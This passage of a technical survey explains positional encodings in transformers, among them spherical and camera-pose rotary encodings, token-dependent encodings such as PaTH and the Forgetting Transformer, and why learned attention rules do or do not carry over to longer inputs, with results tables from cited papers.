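Van de Geijn and colleagues point out that many papers on rotary encodings for images treat the relative property as essential because RoPE works well and is relative. They tested this assumption with two new encodings. Spherical RoPE, which is not relative, divides queries and keys into triplets instead of pairs. It rotates each triplet about one axis by an angle proportional to y, then about another by an angle proportional to x. Uniform RoPE, the single-frequency encoding from their CIFAR100 experiment, remains relative.

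They trained the same vision transformer with each encoding. This model cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy for each encoding, averaged over three training runs.

| Encoding | Relative | Diagonal patterns | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | no | – | 72.7 |
| Uniform RoPE | yes | no | 74.9 |
| Axial RoPE | yes | no | 75.6 |
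| Spherical RoPE | no | yes | 76.4 |
| Axial RoPE, learned frequencies | yes | no | 75.7 |
| Mixed RoPE, learned frequencies | yes | yes | 77.4 |
| Spherical RoPE, learned frequencies | no | yes | 77.4 |

With fixed frequencies, Spherical RoPE outperformed Axial RoPE, and with learned frequencies it tied with Mixed RoPE. On CIFAR100, Mixed RoPE scored 74.7% and Spherical RoPE 74.1%, but that gap is about the same as the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Encodings that can express diagonal patterns did better than those that can't, and this explains the results better than whether an encoding is relative. Uniform RoPE came last among the rotary encodings, so a relative encoding with a poor set of frequencies has no advantage over a non-relative one with a good set.

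Spherical RoPE keeps part of the symmetry, though. The relative matrix for a triplet, leaving out the frequencies, is

(Yaw(x)·Roll(y))ᵀ · Yaw(x′)·Roll(y′) = Roll(−y) · Yaw(x′ − x) · Roll(y′)

Moving both patches sideways leaves this matrix unchanged, but moving them vertically can change it. *Journey Operators for Structured Multi-Axis Composition* (2026) proves that whenever steps along different axes don't commute, an ordered product like this one must give different relative matrices to some pairs of positions with the same displacement. But the matrix may change only when both positions shift in one particular direction, so the experiment is a milder test than one that abandons the relative property entirely.

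Comparisons between LieRE and encodings with commuting generators give mixed results. On CIFAR100, Ostmeier and colleagues report 70.3% accuracy for LieRE and 68.8% for Mixed RoPE, whereas van de Geijn and colleagues found 73.1% for LieRE and 74.7% for Mixed RoPE. *ComRoPE* favors commuting generators, reporting ImageNet gains over LieRE of 1.6% at the training resolution and 2.9% at higher resolution. The training recipes differ, and none of these gaps is large.

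Larger images are the closest analogue to longer texts. When van de Geijn and colleagues tested their ImageNet models at higher resolution, and so with more patches, Spherical RoPE held up best. In a synthetic task by Ostmeier and colleagues, the model must find the letter Y in a picture and report the direction of the arrow at its base. As the pictures grew from 108 to 276 pixels on each side, Mixed RoPE's accuracy fell from 100% to 88.6%, while LieRE with full-sized matrices stayed at 100%. In these tests, models did not need exact shift symmetry to work on larger inputs.

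Van de Geijn and colleagues caution that this may not hold for language, where current models accept 128,000 tokens or more, far more than the number of patches in each of the images they tested. Training on small images with a non-relative encoding covers most combinations of offset and absolute position, and somewhat larger images add only nearby combinations. If the relative matrix changed with absolute position, then in a text a hundred times longer than any in training, even adjacent words would have a relative matrix that the model had never used. A relative encoding prevents this for offsets that occurred in training. The experiment also has no direct counterpart in text, because a sequence needs only one generator, and a matrix always commutes with itself.

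### Why rotations cannot encode a camera's translation

Some video models let the user specify how the camera should move. Each token then has a camera pose, made up of a rotation R and a location o. Poses form a group whose elements don't all commute, since driving forward and then turning left leads to a different place from turning left and then driving forward. Relative to camera i, camera j has the pose (R_iᵀR_j, R_iᵀ(o_j − o_i)), which doesn't depend on the choice of world coordinates.

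A representation of this group would give a relative encoding, as it does for trees. One well-known representation uses 4-by-4 matrices, with the rotation in a 3-by-3 block and the translation in the last column. The translation acts as a shear, as in ALiBi, so its contribution to the logit grows in proportion to the distance between the cameras. In a long driving video, this contribution can outweigh that of the image content.

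Orthogonal matrices would keep the logits bounded, but Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MeRoPE*, proved that they can't register translation at all. The theorem assumes an encoding that transforms each token separately according to its own camera's pose, depends only on relative pose, preserves lengths, is continuous and has finitely many coordinates. Every such encoding assigns the identity matrix to every pure translation. The proof has four main steps:

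1. The relative property and the preservation of length together make the encoding U a representation of the group of poses.
2. Translations commute with each other, so a single change of basis (possibly complex) makes all their matrices diagonal. Each diagonal entry has the form e^(iω·t), where t is the translation and ω is a fixed frequency vector. With d coordinates, there are at most d such vectors.
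3. Rotating by R⁻¹, translating by t and then rotating by R amounts to translating by Rt. The matrices for t and Rt therefore have the same eigenvalues for every t, so any rotation must map the set of frequency vectors to itself.
4. Rotations can carry a nonzero vector to every point of a sphere, which is an infinite set. Since the set of frequency vectors is finite, it can contain only the zero vector, and e^(i0·t) = 1 for every t.

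The third step does not apply to an ordinary image grid, where the group contains only shifts, so rotary encodings work there. They would also work for a robot that moved on a flat floor and could make only quarter turns, because quarter turns map the finite set of frequency vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) to itself. The obstacle is combining translations with a continuous range of rotations.

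A designer therefore has to drop one of the assumptions. Encodings based on the 4-by-4 matrices do not preserve length. Others depend on a fixed world frame or leave out translation. MeRoPE, by Qiao and colleagues, does not treat tokens separately. For each query camera, it expresses the displacement to every other camera in the query camera's own frame, then applies RoPE along the three axes with wavelengths from half a meter to 200 meters.

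One test used nuScenes, a collection of driving videos, to measure how closely the camera motion in generated videos followed the requested path. On the main error measure, which combines rotation and translation, MeRoPE scored 2.32, compared with 2.45 for the best 4-by-4 encoding and 7.96 for a model without camera encoding, though another encoding had a lower translation error. On a second benchmark, with varied lenses, the translation error was 10.99 for MeRoPE and 15.15 for the same 4-by-4 encoding, which had a slightly lower rotation error.

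MeRoPE has to compute separate keys and values for each query camera. A camera-attention block takes about 2.5 times as long as its per-token counterpart and uses three times the memory. Training the whole video model is 3.3% slower.

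## Encodings whose transformations depend on the tokens

A fixed encoding applies the same matrix for every step between a key and a query. Several recent encodings instead compute a matrix from each token. The transformation between key and query then depends on the tokens between them, so attention can track something that changes through the text, such as a running total or the arrangement of a set of objects.

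### From a power to a product

Write H_s for the matrix that the model computes from the token at position s. The logit of a key at position j and a query at position i is then

k_jᵀ · H_(j+1) · H_(j+2) ··· H_i · q_i

with the key first, so that the matrices follow the order of the text. If every H_s is the same matrix W, the product is the power W^(i−j) of the fixed encodings.

Call the product P(j, i). For any position m between j and i, P(j, i) = P(j, m)·P(m, i). This is the group law A(s + t) = A(s)A(t) with stretches of text in place of offsets. The tree encoding follows the same rule, with branches in place of words. Position numbers don't appear in it, so adding ten words at the start of a text leaves the product unchanged, provided each matrix depends only on its own token. (In later layers a token's vector already reflects earlier text, and so may its matrix.)

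However, as with GRAPE-AP, the product no longer depends only on distance. Two pairs of tokens, each five places apart, can have different products if the words between them differ.

### Penalties and angles that add up

When all the matrices commute, their product reduces to a sum. In *Forgetting Transformer*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) compute a forget gate f_s between 0 and 1 from each token s in each head. They add log f_(j+1) + … + log f_i to the logit for query i and key j, which multiplies the key's unnormalized weight by the gates from j+1 through i. With gates of 0.9, 0.5 and 1, a key keeps 45% of that weight after three tokens. If every gate equals e^(−m), the result is ALiBi with slope m.

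Zhang and colleagues show that this is exactly a product of shears like ALiBi's, in which the token at position s contributes a shear by log f_s.

Rotations of a plane also commute, and their angles add. Suppose a token for the number g rotates the plane by g × 72°. After the numbers 3, 4 and 2, the total angle is 648°, or 288° after removing a full turn. This is 4 × 72°, and 4 is the remainder when 3 + 4 + 2 is divided by 5. If the model rotates a query in advance to match 288°, the first token gets its highest logit exactly when the remainder is 4. Rotating by g × 360°/m instead tracks the running total modulo m.

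Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, add learned rotations of this kind to linear attention and report better recall and state tracking (following something that changes with each token). They argue that such models also need decay. A linear-attention model compresses the whole past into a fixed-size state, and rotation alone never discards anything from it. They compare decay to fading a recording in and out before analyzing its frequencies, which reduces the smearing that an abrupt start and stop cause in the spectrum.

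The evidence for token-dependent angles is weaker in ordinary softmax attention. In benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues, token-dependent angles performed about as well as the fixed GRAPE rotations, and neither clearly improved on RoPE.

A more basic limit of commuting matrices is that their product depends on how often each token occurs between the key and the query, but not on the order of those tokens.

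### Permutations of five objects

In a group word problem, the input is a sequence of group elements and the model must output their product. With addition modulo 5, order makes no difference. With permutations of five objects, it does. Let a swap the objects in slots 1 and 2, and let b swap those in slots 2 and 3:

```
a, b, a, b:   ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → CBADE → CABDE
a, a, b, b:   ABCDE → BACDE → ABCDE → ACBDE → ABCDE
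```

Both sequences contain each swap twice, but only the second restores the original arrangement. An encoding with commuting matrices gives both sequences the same product.

Complexity theory distinguishes these problems precisely by how deep a circuit must be to solve them. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve at every input length. The gates in these circuits may take any number of inputs, and some check whether enough of their inputs are true. In NC¹, AND and OR gates take only two inputs each, but the depth may grow logarithmically with input length. Composing n permutations is in NC¹ because a circuit can combine neighbors in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on.

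Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and theorists conjecture that some NC¹ problems are not in TC⁰. Composing permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete, meaning that simple constant-depth circuits can translate every NC¹ problem into it. If the conjecture holds, no family of TC⁰ circuits can solve this composition problem at every input length. The standard transformers that theorists have analyzed, including those with RoPE, can solve only problems in TC⁰ when their depth is fixed and their numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

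The dividing line is closer to solvability than to commutativity. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, note that constant-depth circuits with modular counting gates suffice for solvable groups, which are built up from commutative ones. The permutations of three or four objects form solvable groups even though they don't all commute. With five or more objects, the permutation group is no longer solvable.

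### PaTH attention

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PaTH Attention*, designed an encoding that can compose such permutations. Each token produces a unit vector w and a number β between 0 and 2, which define the matrix

H = I − β·wwᵀ

The matrix H multiplies the part of a vector along w by 1 − β and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. With β near 0, it barely changes the vector. With β = 1 it erases the part along w, and with β = 2 it reverses that part's sign, which makes H a Householder matrix. For w = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two coordinates.

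Their main theorem is that a single layer with two heads can solve an NC¹-complete problem, namely deciding whether n swaps of five objects restore the original order. The construction works as follows:

1. A start token has the key (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, −1). All other keys are zero.
2. Each swap token produces the matrix that swaps the corresponding two of the first five coordinates. By the end, these coordinates list the objects in their final order.
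3. The last token's query is n·(1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 54.5). Its logit with the start token is n times the dot product of the final order with (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), minus 54.5n.
4. That dot product is 55 if the objects are back in order and at most 54 otherwise, so the logit is positive only for the original order.
5. The second head attends equally to all tokens. The start token's weight in the first head exceeds its weight in the second exactly when the logit is positive.

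For the swaps a, b, a, b, the final order is (3, 1, 2, 4, 5) and the dot product is 3 + 2 + 6 + 16 + 25 = 52. The logit is 4 × (52 − 54.5) = −10, so the start token gets almost no weight in the first head, compared with 1/5 in the second. For a, a, b, b, the logit is 2 and the start token's weight in the first head is 0.65.

To test whether training produces such weights, Yang and colleagues used another NC¹-complete problem, a word problem on the 60 even permutations of five objects. PaTH passed 90% accuracy with fewer layers than the other encodings.

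PaTH was also tested on flip-flop language modeling, in which a sequence of instructions writes, reads or ignores bits, and the model must recall the last bit written. When 98% of the instructions were "ignore", a different proportion than in training, a one-layer PaTH model had an error rate of 0.0001%, compared with 36.3% for the Forgetting Transformer and 40.3% for RoPE. The task doesn't require non-commuting matrices. In the proof that PaTH can solve it, each new write uses β = 1 to erase the keys of earlier ones. PaTH also computes w from a window of three tokens, so a bit's matrix can depend on the instruction before it, which may explain part of PaTH's advantage over the other one-layer models.

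### What the products cost

The Forgetting Transformer takes little compute to run. It stores one running sum of log-gates per token in each head, and the penalty between two positions is the difference of their sums.

PaTH takes more computation than RoPE, which rotates each key once and stores it. PaTH could do something similar only by inverting the accumulated product, but a matrix with β = 1 has no inverse, and matrices with β near 1 have very large inverses. PaTH therefore updates every stored key whenever a new token arrives. Each update computes one dot product and subtracts a multiple of w from the key, and the model can then use ordinary attention code.

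The product of a block of these matrices equals the identity minus a low-rank matrix, so the program can compute it during training without multiplying the matrices one by one. In speed tests with 64 coordinates per head, PaTH was modestly slower than RoPE but faster than the Forgetting Transformer. Larger heads increase the overhead.

Numerical precision is a harder problem. In the common 16-bit format, rounding can push 1 − β slightly below −1, and repeated multiplication then makes the vectors grow until training diverges. Yang and colleagues prevent this by keeping β below 2, but an exact swap needs β = 2. At β = 1.98, a component reflected 100 times keeps only 13% of its length. Zhang and colleagues object that PaTH's matrices shrink vectors and are nearly singular, which they think may hurt its performance on long contexts.

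An existing model can be converted to PaTH, but this doesn't always improve its performance. The PaTH version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a heavily trained RoPE model, scored 21.9% on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, up from 18.1% for the original, but its score on MATH fell from 69.1% to 65.4%.

### Updating the encoding from layer to layer

*Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an encoding called TAPE. Each token has a positional array alongside its usual vector, and the arrays start out as RoPE's rotation matrices. In every layer, the logits depend on products of the query's and key's arrays. The layer then mixes the arrays using the attention weights, and a small network transforms the result according to the token's content.

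Every update must be equivariant to orthogonal matrices. If you multiply all the arrays by the same orthogonal matrix, the updated arrays are multiplied by it too, and the logits stay the same. Zhu and colleagues conclude that shifting all positions doesn't change the model's output. The argument appears to have a gap, because a shift rotates RoPE's pairs by different angles and the small network mixes those pairs.

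They also prove that TAPE can solve NC¹-complete problems with a constant number of layers, by relating its updates to PaTH's accumulated products. TAPE needs about 14% more arithmetic than RoPE in a model with 155 million parameters, and its optimized attention layers take about 23% longer to run.

In the TAPE paper's test of length generalization, models trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits were tested on numbers of up to 80. Averaged over all pairs of lengths, TAPE got 32.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 27.0% for FIRE, an encoding that learns its bias with a small network, and 26.3% for RoPE. About a quarter of these pairs lie within the training range, so a model that solved only those would score about 25%. TAPE did better than the other two, but it still failed on most of the longer sums.

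### Tracking permutations beyond the training length

Fujii and Yamakita tested length generalization on group word problems. They started from Mamba-3, a recurrent model whose state decays and rotates by token-dependent amounts. These transformations commute. Fujii and Yamakita added a term −β·kkᵀ, where k is a unit vector computed from the token, much like PaTH's w. Two of the resulting matrices commute only if their vectors are parallel or perpendicular, or if one β is zero. Swaps behave the same way, since swapping slots 1 and 2 commutes with swapping slots 3 and 4 but not with swapping slots 2 and 3.

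In the permutation task, each input swapped two neighboring objects, and the model had to name the resulting arrangement. Training sequences had at most 64 elements. At that length, a standard Mamba-3 scored 0.8% with one block and 53% with four, while a single block with the new term scored 100%. On addition modulo 5, one standard block scored 99.9%.

The table shows the average accuracy of the extended model on longer sequences. Its last column is for a version without rotations.

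| Sequence length | Addition modulo 5 | Permutations | Permutations, no rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 128 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 256 | 94.4% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 512 | 66.2% | 55.3% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 42.1% | 19.6% | 91.5% |
| 2,048 | – | 3.2% | 67.3% |

A single block needed the added expressive power to learn the permutation task, but that power didn't guarantee length generalization. All five models without rotations were perfect up to length 512, but at length 2,048 their accuracy ranged from 4.5% to 100%. Addition modulo 5 is easier in theory, yet the model with rotations failed on it at lengths where the model without them still composed permutations perfectly.

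Fujii and Yamakita suggest that rotations introduce an unnecessary dependence on phase, because a swap has the same meaning wherever it occurs. Small errors could also accumulate. If a model tracks a total modulo 5 with 72° steps and each token adds an error of 0.1° in the same direction, the error is 6.4° after 64 tokens and 51° after 512, which gives the wrong remainder because it exceeds half a step (36°).

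The new term also helped in a simulated shell game, in which five cups change places at irregular intervals and the model must identify the one hiding a ball. After training on at most 16 swaps, the extended model found the ball 88% of the time after 128 swaps, and a version without rotations found it 96% of the time. DeltaProduct, a recurrent model that also uses reflections, scored 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Both models can represent the rule for swapping cups, so that ability doesn't explain the difference.

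### Language models on longer text

Yang and colleagues also trained language models with about 760 million parameters on 4,096-token sequences. The table compares the encodings' scores, in percent, on six standard benchmarks, RULER (a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts), and phone-book lookup. PaTH-FoX combines PaTH with the forget gates of the Forgetting Transformer.

| Encoding | Standard benchmarks | RULER, 4K tokens | RULER, 16K | Phone book, 4K | Phone book, 8K |
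|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 52.7 | 35.7 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 53.1 | 41.6 | 4.9 | 38.5 | 17.7 |
| PaTH | 54.2 | 44.6 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| PaTH-FoX | 54.2 | 42.3 | 22.6 | 93.8 | 66.6 |

PaTH did much better than RoPE on RULER at four times the training length, but no better on the phone book task at twice the training length. Its perplexity was stable up to about 32,000 tokens and then rose. Both models with forget gates remained stable up to 64,000 tokens, and PaTH-FoX had the lower perplexity, especially on code, where a model often has to track the values of variables. The forget gates add only a commuting penalty, so the less expressive part of the encoding produced much of the gain on longer text.

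Lin and colleagues trained their models on 16,384-token sequences, and the Forgetting Transformer predicted text better than a RoPE transformer both within that length and beyond it. But performance beyond the training length varied considerably with the learning rate and the amount of training data. More training often made it worse, and they suggest the models may gradually overfit to the training length.

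## When a rule learned on short inputs carries over to long ones

Suppose an attention head has learned, on inputs of up to 16 tokens, to attend to the token two places back. Under a relative encoding, a given query and key two places apart have the same logit in an input of 1,000 tokens as in one of 16. This is a good reason to hope the head will also work on the longer input, but it doesn't guarantee it.

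### The argument in four premises

The full argument for such a head runs as follows:

1. For a given query and key, the logit depends on positions only through the offset.
2. Training selects a positional kernel that peaks at the offset the task requires.
3. None of the offsets that first become available in longer inputs scores higher than this peak.
4. Softmax leaves enough weight on the peak to determine the output.

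If all four conditions hold, the head attends to the right token at the longer length. The group law guarantees only the first, because it makes the matrix between query and key equal to A(i − j) at every length, regardless of what the model has learned.

The second premise fails if the encoding has no kernel with the required peak, if training produces a different kernel that fits the short inputs equally well, or if the task requires a different offset at each length. The third can fail because the kernel was never evaluated at the new offsets during training. The fourth can fail even when the peak stays in the right place, because each added token receives some of the attention weight.

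### A head that copies the token K places back

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, tested the argument on a very small model with one layer and one head of 64 coordinates. Each input is a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model must output the token K places before the last one. Training inputs had 8 to 16 tokens, and test inputs had up to 48.

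With K = 1, RoPE's accuracy was 1.00 at length 12 and 0.83 at length 48. A learned absolute encoding also reached 1.00 within the training range but dropped to about 0.07 beyond it, compared with 0.05 for guessing. With K = 2, RoPE still scored 1.00 at length 48. In every run and at every test length, RoPE's average attention peaked exactly K places back.

To see how the head does this, Singh and colleagues averaged the queries and the keys over all tokens. Because the tokens are random and independent, the average logit between two different positions is the logit of the average query and the average key. This makes it a rotary kernel, a sum of cosines cos(ω_m t + φ_m) in the offset t, whose amplitudes and phases come from the two averages. If every phase φ_m equals −ω_m K, all the cosines equal 1 at t = K. No other offset can then score higher, including offsets that never occurred in training,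 so this alignment would guarantee both the second and third premises.

The trained heads came close to it. With K = 2 and K = 3, the average key accounted for at least 80% of the keys' squared length, and the same was true of queries, so most of each vector was a direction that all tokens shared. If the keys of different tokens pointed in unrelated directions, their average would account for about 1/64, or 1.6%. With K = 2, the average query and average key had a cosine similarity of 0.07, but rotating the key by two positions raised it to 0.83.

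Singh and colleagues proved that aligned phases are the only way for a kernel to reach the largest value that the amplitudes allow. But a kernel can peak at the right offset over a limited range without reaching that value, so their claim that this geometry is forced is too strong.

When K = 1, the average kernel instead peaks at offset 0, the query's own position, and the head uses content to move its attention one place back. The query and key at offset 0 always come from the same token, so a learned penalty on matching tokens suppresses that position. RoPE's accuracy of 0.83 therefore comes from the only case where the shared direction alone doesn't select the target.

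### Why learned position vectors fail

Training on inputs of at most 16 tokens never uses the learned position vectors after the sixteenth, so they receive no gradient. They keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if the optimizer applies weight decay. At length 48, neither the query's position vector nor the target's holds any information about the task.

The head then attends to a place inside the training range. With K = 2 and strong weight decay, this was usually position 13, counting from zero, which is where the target lies in a 16-token input. Singh and colleagues tried interpolating the table, reusing its last trained vector and rescaling the positions, but accuracy stayed at chance. (Training with randomly chosen positions from a larger range does help, because it trains the missing vectors.)

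They also trained a model with two layers and four heads to shift a whole sequence by three places. At length 48, the model scored 1.00 with RoPE and 0.37 with the learned encoding. The lower score is close to 16/48, the share of positions within the training range.

The contrast in their title doesn't hold for every task. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) trained models to attend to a fixed place, such as the third token of the input. After training on at most 20 tokens, a learned absolute encoding scored 1.00 at length 80, while RoPE scored 0.14. Their models with the learned encoding reuse the last trained vector for all later positions, so a query at position 70 attends to the third token just as a query at position 19 does. Reusing that vector didn't help in the copying task because the target there also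 moves into the untrained range.

### Scores at offsets that training never reached

A control experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that the group law doesn't guarantee the third premise. They kept RoPE but removed the softmax, so that the raw logits weighted the values directly. With K = 2, accuracy was 0.96 at length 16 and 0.07 at length 48. The logit still depended on positions only through the offset, but the training data constrained the kernel at only 16 offsets. With 32 frequencies, each with its own amplitude and phase, many kernels agree at those offsets and differ everywhere else. Training without the softmax produced a kernel that was large at the new offsets, and the average query and key were hardly aligned.

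Models with softmax can fail in the same way. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 345 million parameters on 8,192-token inputs and had them retrieve a single item from longer ones. With RoPE, accuracy fell from 100% at the training length to zero at twice that length. HoPE, a variant that stops every rotation with a period longer than 4,096 tokens, still scored 99%. Each remaining rotation completes at least two turns within the training window, so a longer input produces no new angle in any single pair. Both models had the same number of tokens to search, so RoPE's failure must come from its slow pairs and not from the number of competing tokens.

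The slow pairs in Singh and colleagues' model also reached new angles between lengths 16 and 48. This did no harm, probably because their phases were nearly aligned with the target, so turning further could only lower the logit. In a language model, however, the phases vary with the content, and a slow pair that pointed away from the query throughout training can turn toward it in a longer text.

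### How added tokens dilute attention

Suppose the target's logit ℓ* exceeds every other logit by at least a margin μ. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(ℓ*) gives the target's weight in an input of L tokens:

```
a = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(ℓ_j − ℓ*))       sum over the L − 1 other tokens
  ≥ 1 / (1 + (L − 1)·e^(−μ))        each term is at most e^(−μ)
```

Under this bound, keeping at least 90% of the weight on the target requires a margin of ln(9(L − 1)), which grows like log L.

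| Input length L | Guaranteed weight with μ = 5 | Margin that guarantees 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 4.9 |
| 48 | 0.76 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

The actual weight may be much higher than this lower bound. In Singh and colleagues' model with K = 2, the smallest margin was 2.3, which guarantees a weight of only 0.18 at length 48. The observed weight was 0.69, because most competing tokens scored far below the strongest competitor. The observed weights roughly follow 1/a = 1.06 + 0.0067(L − 1). Since 0.0067 is e^(−5), the weight is diluted about as fast as if every competitor scored 5 below the target. If the same line held up to 1,000 tokens, the weight at that length would be 0.13.

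A low weight doesn't always cause an error. At a weight of 0.13, the remaining 0.87 would be spread over 20 kinds of token, about 0.04 each, so the right answer would still be well ahead. Dilution is more likely to cause an error when the competing tokens favor the same wrong answer.

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the target token's attention weight. If m other tokens have logits within Δ of the target's, its weight is at most 1/(1 + me^(−Δ)). When a constant share of the input falls within that margin, the weight must tend to zero as the input grows.

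When query and key vectors have bounded norm, a rotary kernel stays between two fixed values, which limits how far a target's logit can exceed the others. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that with bounded logits, all softmax weights shrink in proportion to 1/L, where L is the input length. Rotary attention therefore can't stay concentrated on one target as inputs keep getting longer. ALiBi avoids this limit because its penalties keep growing with distance, but this helps only nearby targets, since distant tokens receive almost no weight.

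T5's biases are at the other extreme, because all distant offsets share one bias and their combined weight grows in proportion to their number. Singh and colleagues found that a model with this kind of bias could learn any offset K, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer inputs.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one attempt to restore the margin in trained models, which multiplies every logit by s·log L, where s is a constant. A gap of g between the target and its competitors then becomes s·g·log L, and the competitors' total attention weight relative to the target's is about L · L^(−sg). This ratio shrinks with length only if s·g is greater than 1, so when the gap is too small, the head still attends less to the target as inputs get longer.

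Hu and colleagues applied a gentler version to their HoPE model without retraining it, multiplying the query at each position p beyond the training length by about 1 + 0.1·ln(p/8,192). At 131,072 tokens the factor is only 1.28, but accuracy in retrieving a single item rose from 0% to 98%. This fits the bound, which requires the margin to grow by ln r to keep the same weight when an input is r times longer than the training length. The scaling adds 0.1·μ·ln r, where μ is the margin at the training length, so a margin of 10 is just enough. Dilution can't have been the only obstacle in harder tasks, which improved less. Accuracy rose from 0% to 48% when the text also contained similar items under other keys, and from 0% to 6% when the model had to trace a chain of variable assignments.

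Bansal and colleagues report a similar decline in existing models. They planted one bug in a code repository and found that Qwen3 models located it less often as they were given more of the surrounding code. However, more code also contains more lines that look like bugs, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of dilution from that of a harder search.

### Offsets that grow with the input

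The offset that a task requires can change with the length of the input, but the second premise is worded as if there were only one. To copy the first half of an input into the second half, a head must look back 10 places when the input has 20 tokens and 30 places when it has 60.

Han and colleagues developed a transfer score to test whether a kernel would carry over to longer inputs. They take a head whose logits depend only on position, fit its kernel to the task at length 20, and compute the same kernel on a longer input. The score is the share of new query positions where the target has the highest logit, with ties counted as failures. They don't need to check earlier positions, because the causal mask hides the added tokens from them. Computing the score doesn't require training a transformer.

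Their main theorem concerns relative kernels that reach their highest value at exactly one offset, c. Any query with at least c tokens before it selects the token c places back, however long the input is. As inputs grow, the score can therefore approach 1 only if the task requires offset c at all but a vanishing share of positions. The encoding must also be able to produce a kernel that peaks at c and solves the task at the training length. RoPE can do this for "the previous token" or "five places back". For copying, a kernel that peaks at offset 10 works at length 20 but scores zero at length 60.

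A relative kernel cannot reverse the input, even at length 20. The queries at positions 17 and 18 can both look back either 15 or 17 places. The query at position 18 must look back 17 places, so the kernel must be higher at distance 17 than at distance 15, but the query at position 17 must look back 15 places, which requires the opposite.

The theorem assumes that the kernel has a maximum. A kernel that keeps rising with distance has none, and it selects the first token at every length, even though the offset to that token grows. ALiBi would have such a kernel if its slopes were negative, but they are all positive.

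Sinusoidal encodings fail for a different reason. For any fixed offset, some query and key matrices give a kernel that peaks at that offset at every length, but fitting the kernel at length 20 doesn't find them. For the previous-token task, the fitted kernel had a transfer score of 0.45 at length 60 and 0.34 at length 128. Increasing the number of frequencies from 8 to 32 lowered the score at length 60 from 0.47 to zero. With more frequencies, more kernels fit the short inputs, and most of these kernels are wrong on long inputs.

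Han and colleagues compared the score with 2,625 accuracy measurements from 525 small transformers, each tested at five lengths. The models covered every combination of five encodings, seven tasks and three sizes, with five random seeds for each. The table shows some of the transfer scores at length 60 and the models' accuracy beyond the training length. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.08.

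| Encoding | Token to attend to | Transfer score | Accuracy, one head | Accuracy, two layers of four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | previous | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| RoPE | five back | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| RoPE | half the input back | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Sinusoidal | three back | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Learned absolute | previous | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Learned absolute | first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
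| ALiBi | previous | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| NoPE | first | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

For single-head models, the score separated the 6 combinations of encoding and task that carried over from the 29 that didn't. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it "matches but does not beat" a simple rule already in common use, which is that models with relative encodings carry over rules about fixed offsets, and models with absolute encodings carry over rules about fixed positions. They present the theorem as an explanation of this rule. They looked for a case where the score would predict better than the rule, but found one where it predicted worse. When they slowed all of RoPE's rotations to 3% of their usual speed, the score for "three back" was zero, but trained models reached 0.88.

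The last two rows show that a low score doesn't rule out success in larger models. The theorem covers one head that uses position alone, and additional heads and layers can combine position with content.

### Two results for ALiBi on the previous token

Singh and colleagues report that a single ALiBi head finds the previous token with about 0.97 accuracy, even on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.18 on what looks like the same task. Both groups agree that ALiBi's kernel can't peak at the previous token, because its linear penalty is always smallest at the query's own position.

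The success must therefore depend on content. As with RoPE at K = 1, the head can learn to penalize keys that match the query's own token. This removes offset 0, leaving the previous token as the nearest. The method fails when the previous token matches the current one, which occurs in 5% of cases with a vocabulary of 20, so an accuracy of 0.97 is plausible. It can't work for K = 2, because the head would also have to suppress the previous token, which could be any token. Singh and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.11 to 0.13 for K = 2, and the head attended to the previous token instead.

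The trick also needs a steep slope, which may explain why it failed in the other experiment. For n heads, Press and colleagues start the slopes at 2^(−8/n), so the steepest slope is 1/4 in a model with four heads but only 1/256 in a model with one. At a slope of 1/256, the token two places back gets 99.6% as much weight as the previous one, so removing offset 0 leaves nearly uniform attention. If Han and colleagues followed the usual rule, their single head could barely distinguish neighboring tokens, while their larger models, which scored 1.00, could. Varying the slope of a single head would test this explanation.

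### Matching by content

Some heads find their target by its content, so the offset can be any length. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the best-known example, the induction head, as the second part of a two-step mechanism. First, a head in an early layer copies into each token the identity of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and predicts that the attended token will come next. In "Ada met Ben, then Ada", the induction head at the last "Ada" attends to "met", which carries a record that "Ada" came before it, and predicts "met" as the next token.

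The first step requires a fixed offset of one, which a relative encoding can carry over to longer inputs. The second step doesn't involve the offset. The first three premises therefore don't limit the length of a sequence of distinct tokens that the two steps can copy together. The fourth still applies, because the matching key has to stand out from more of the other keys in a longer input.

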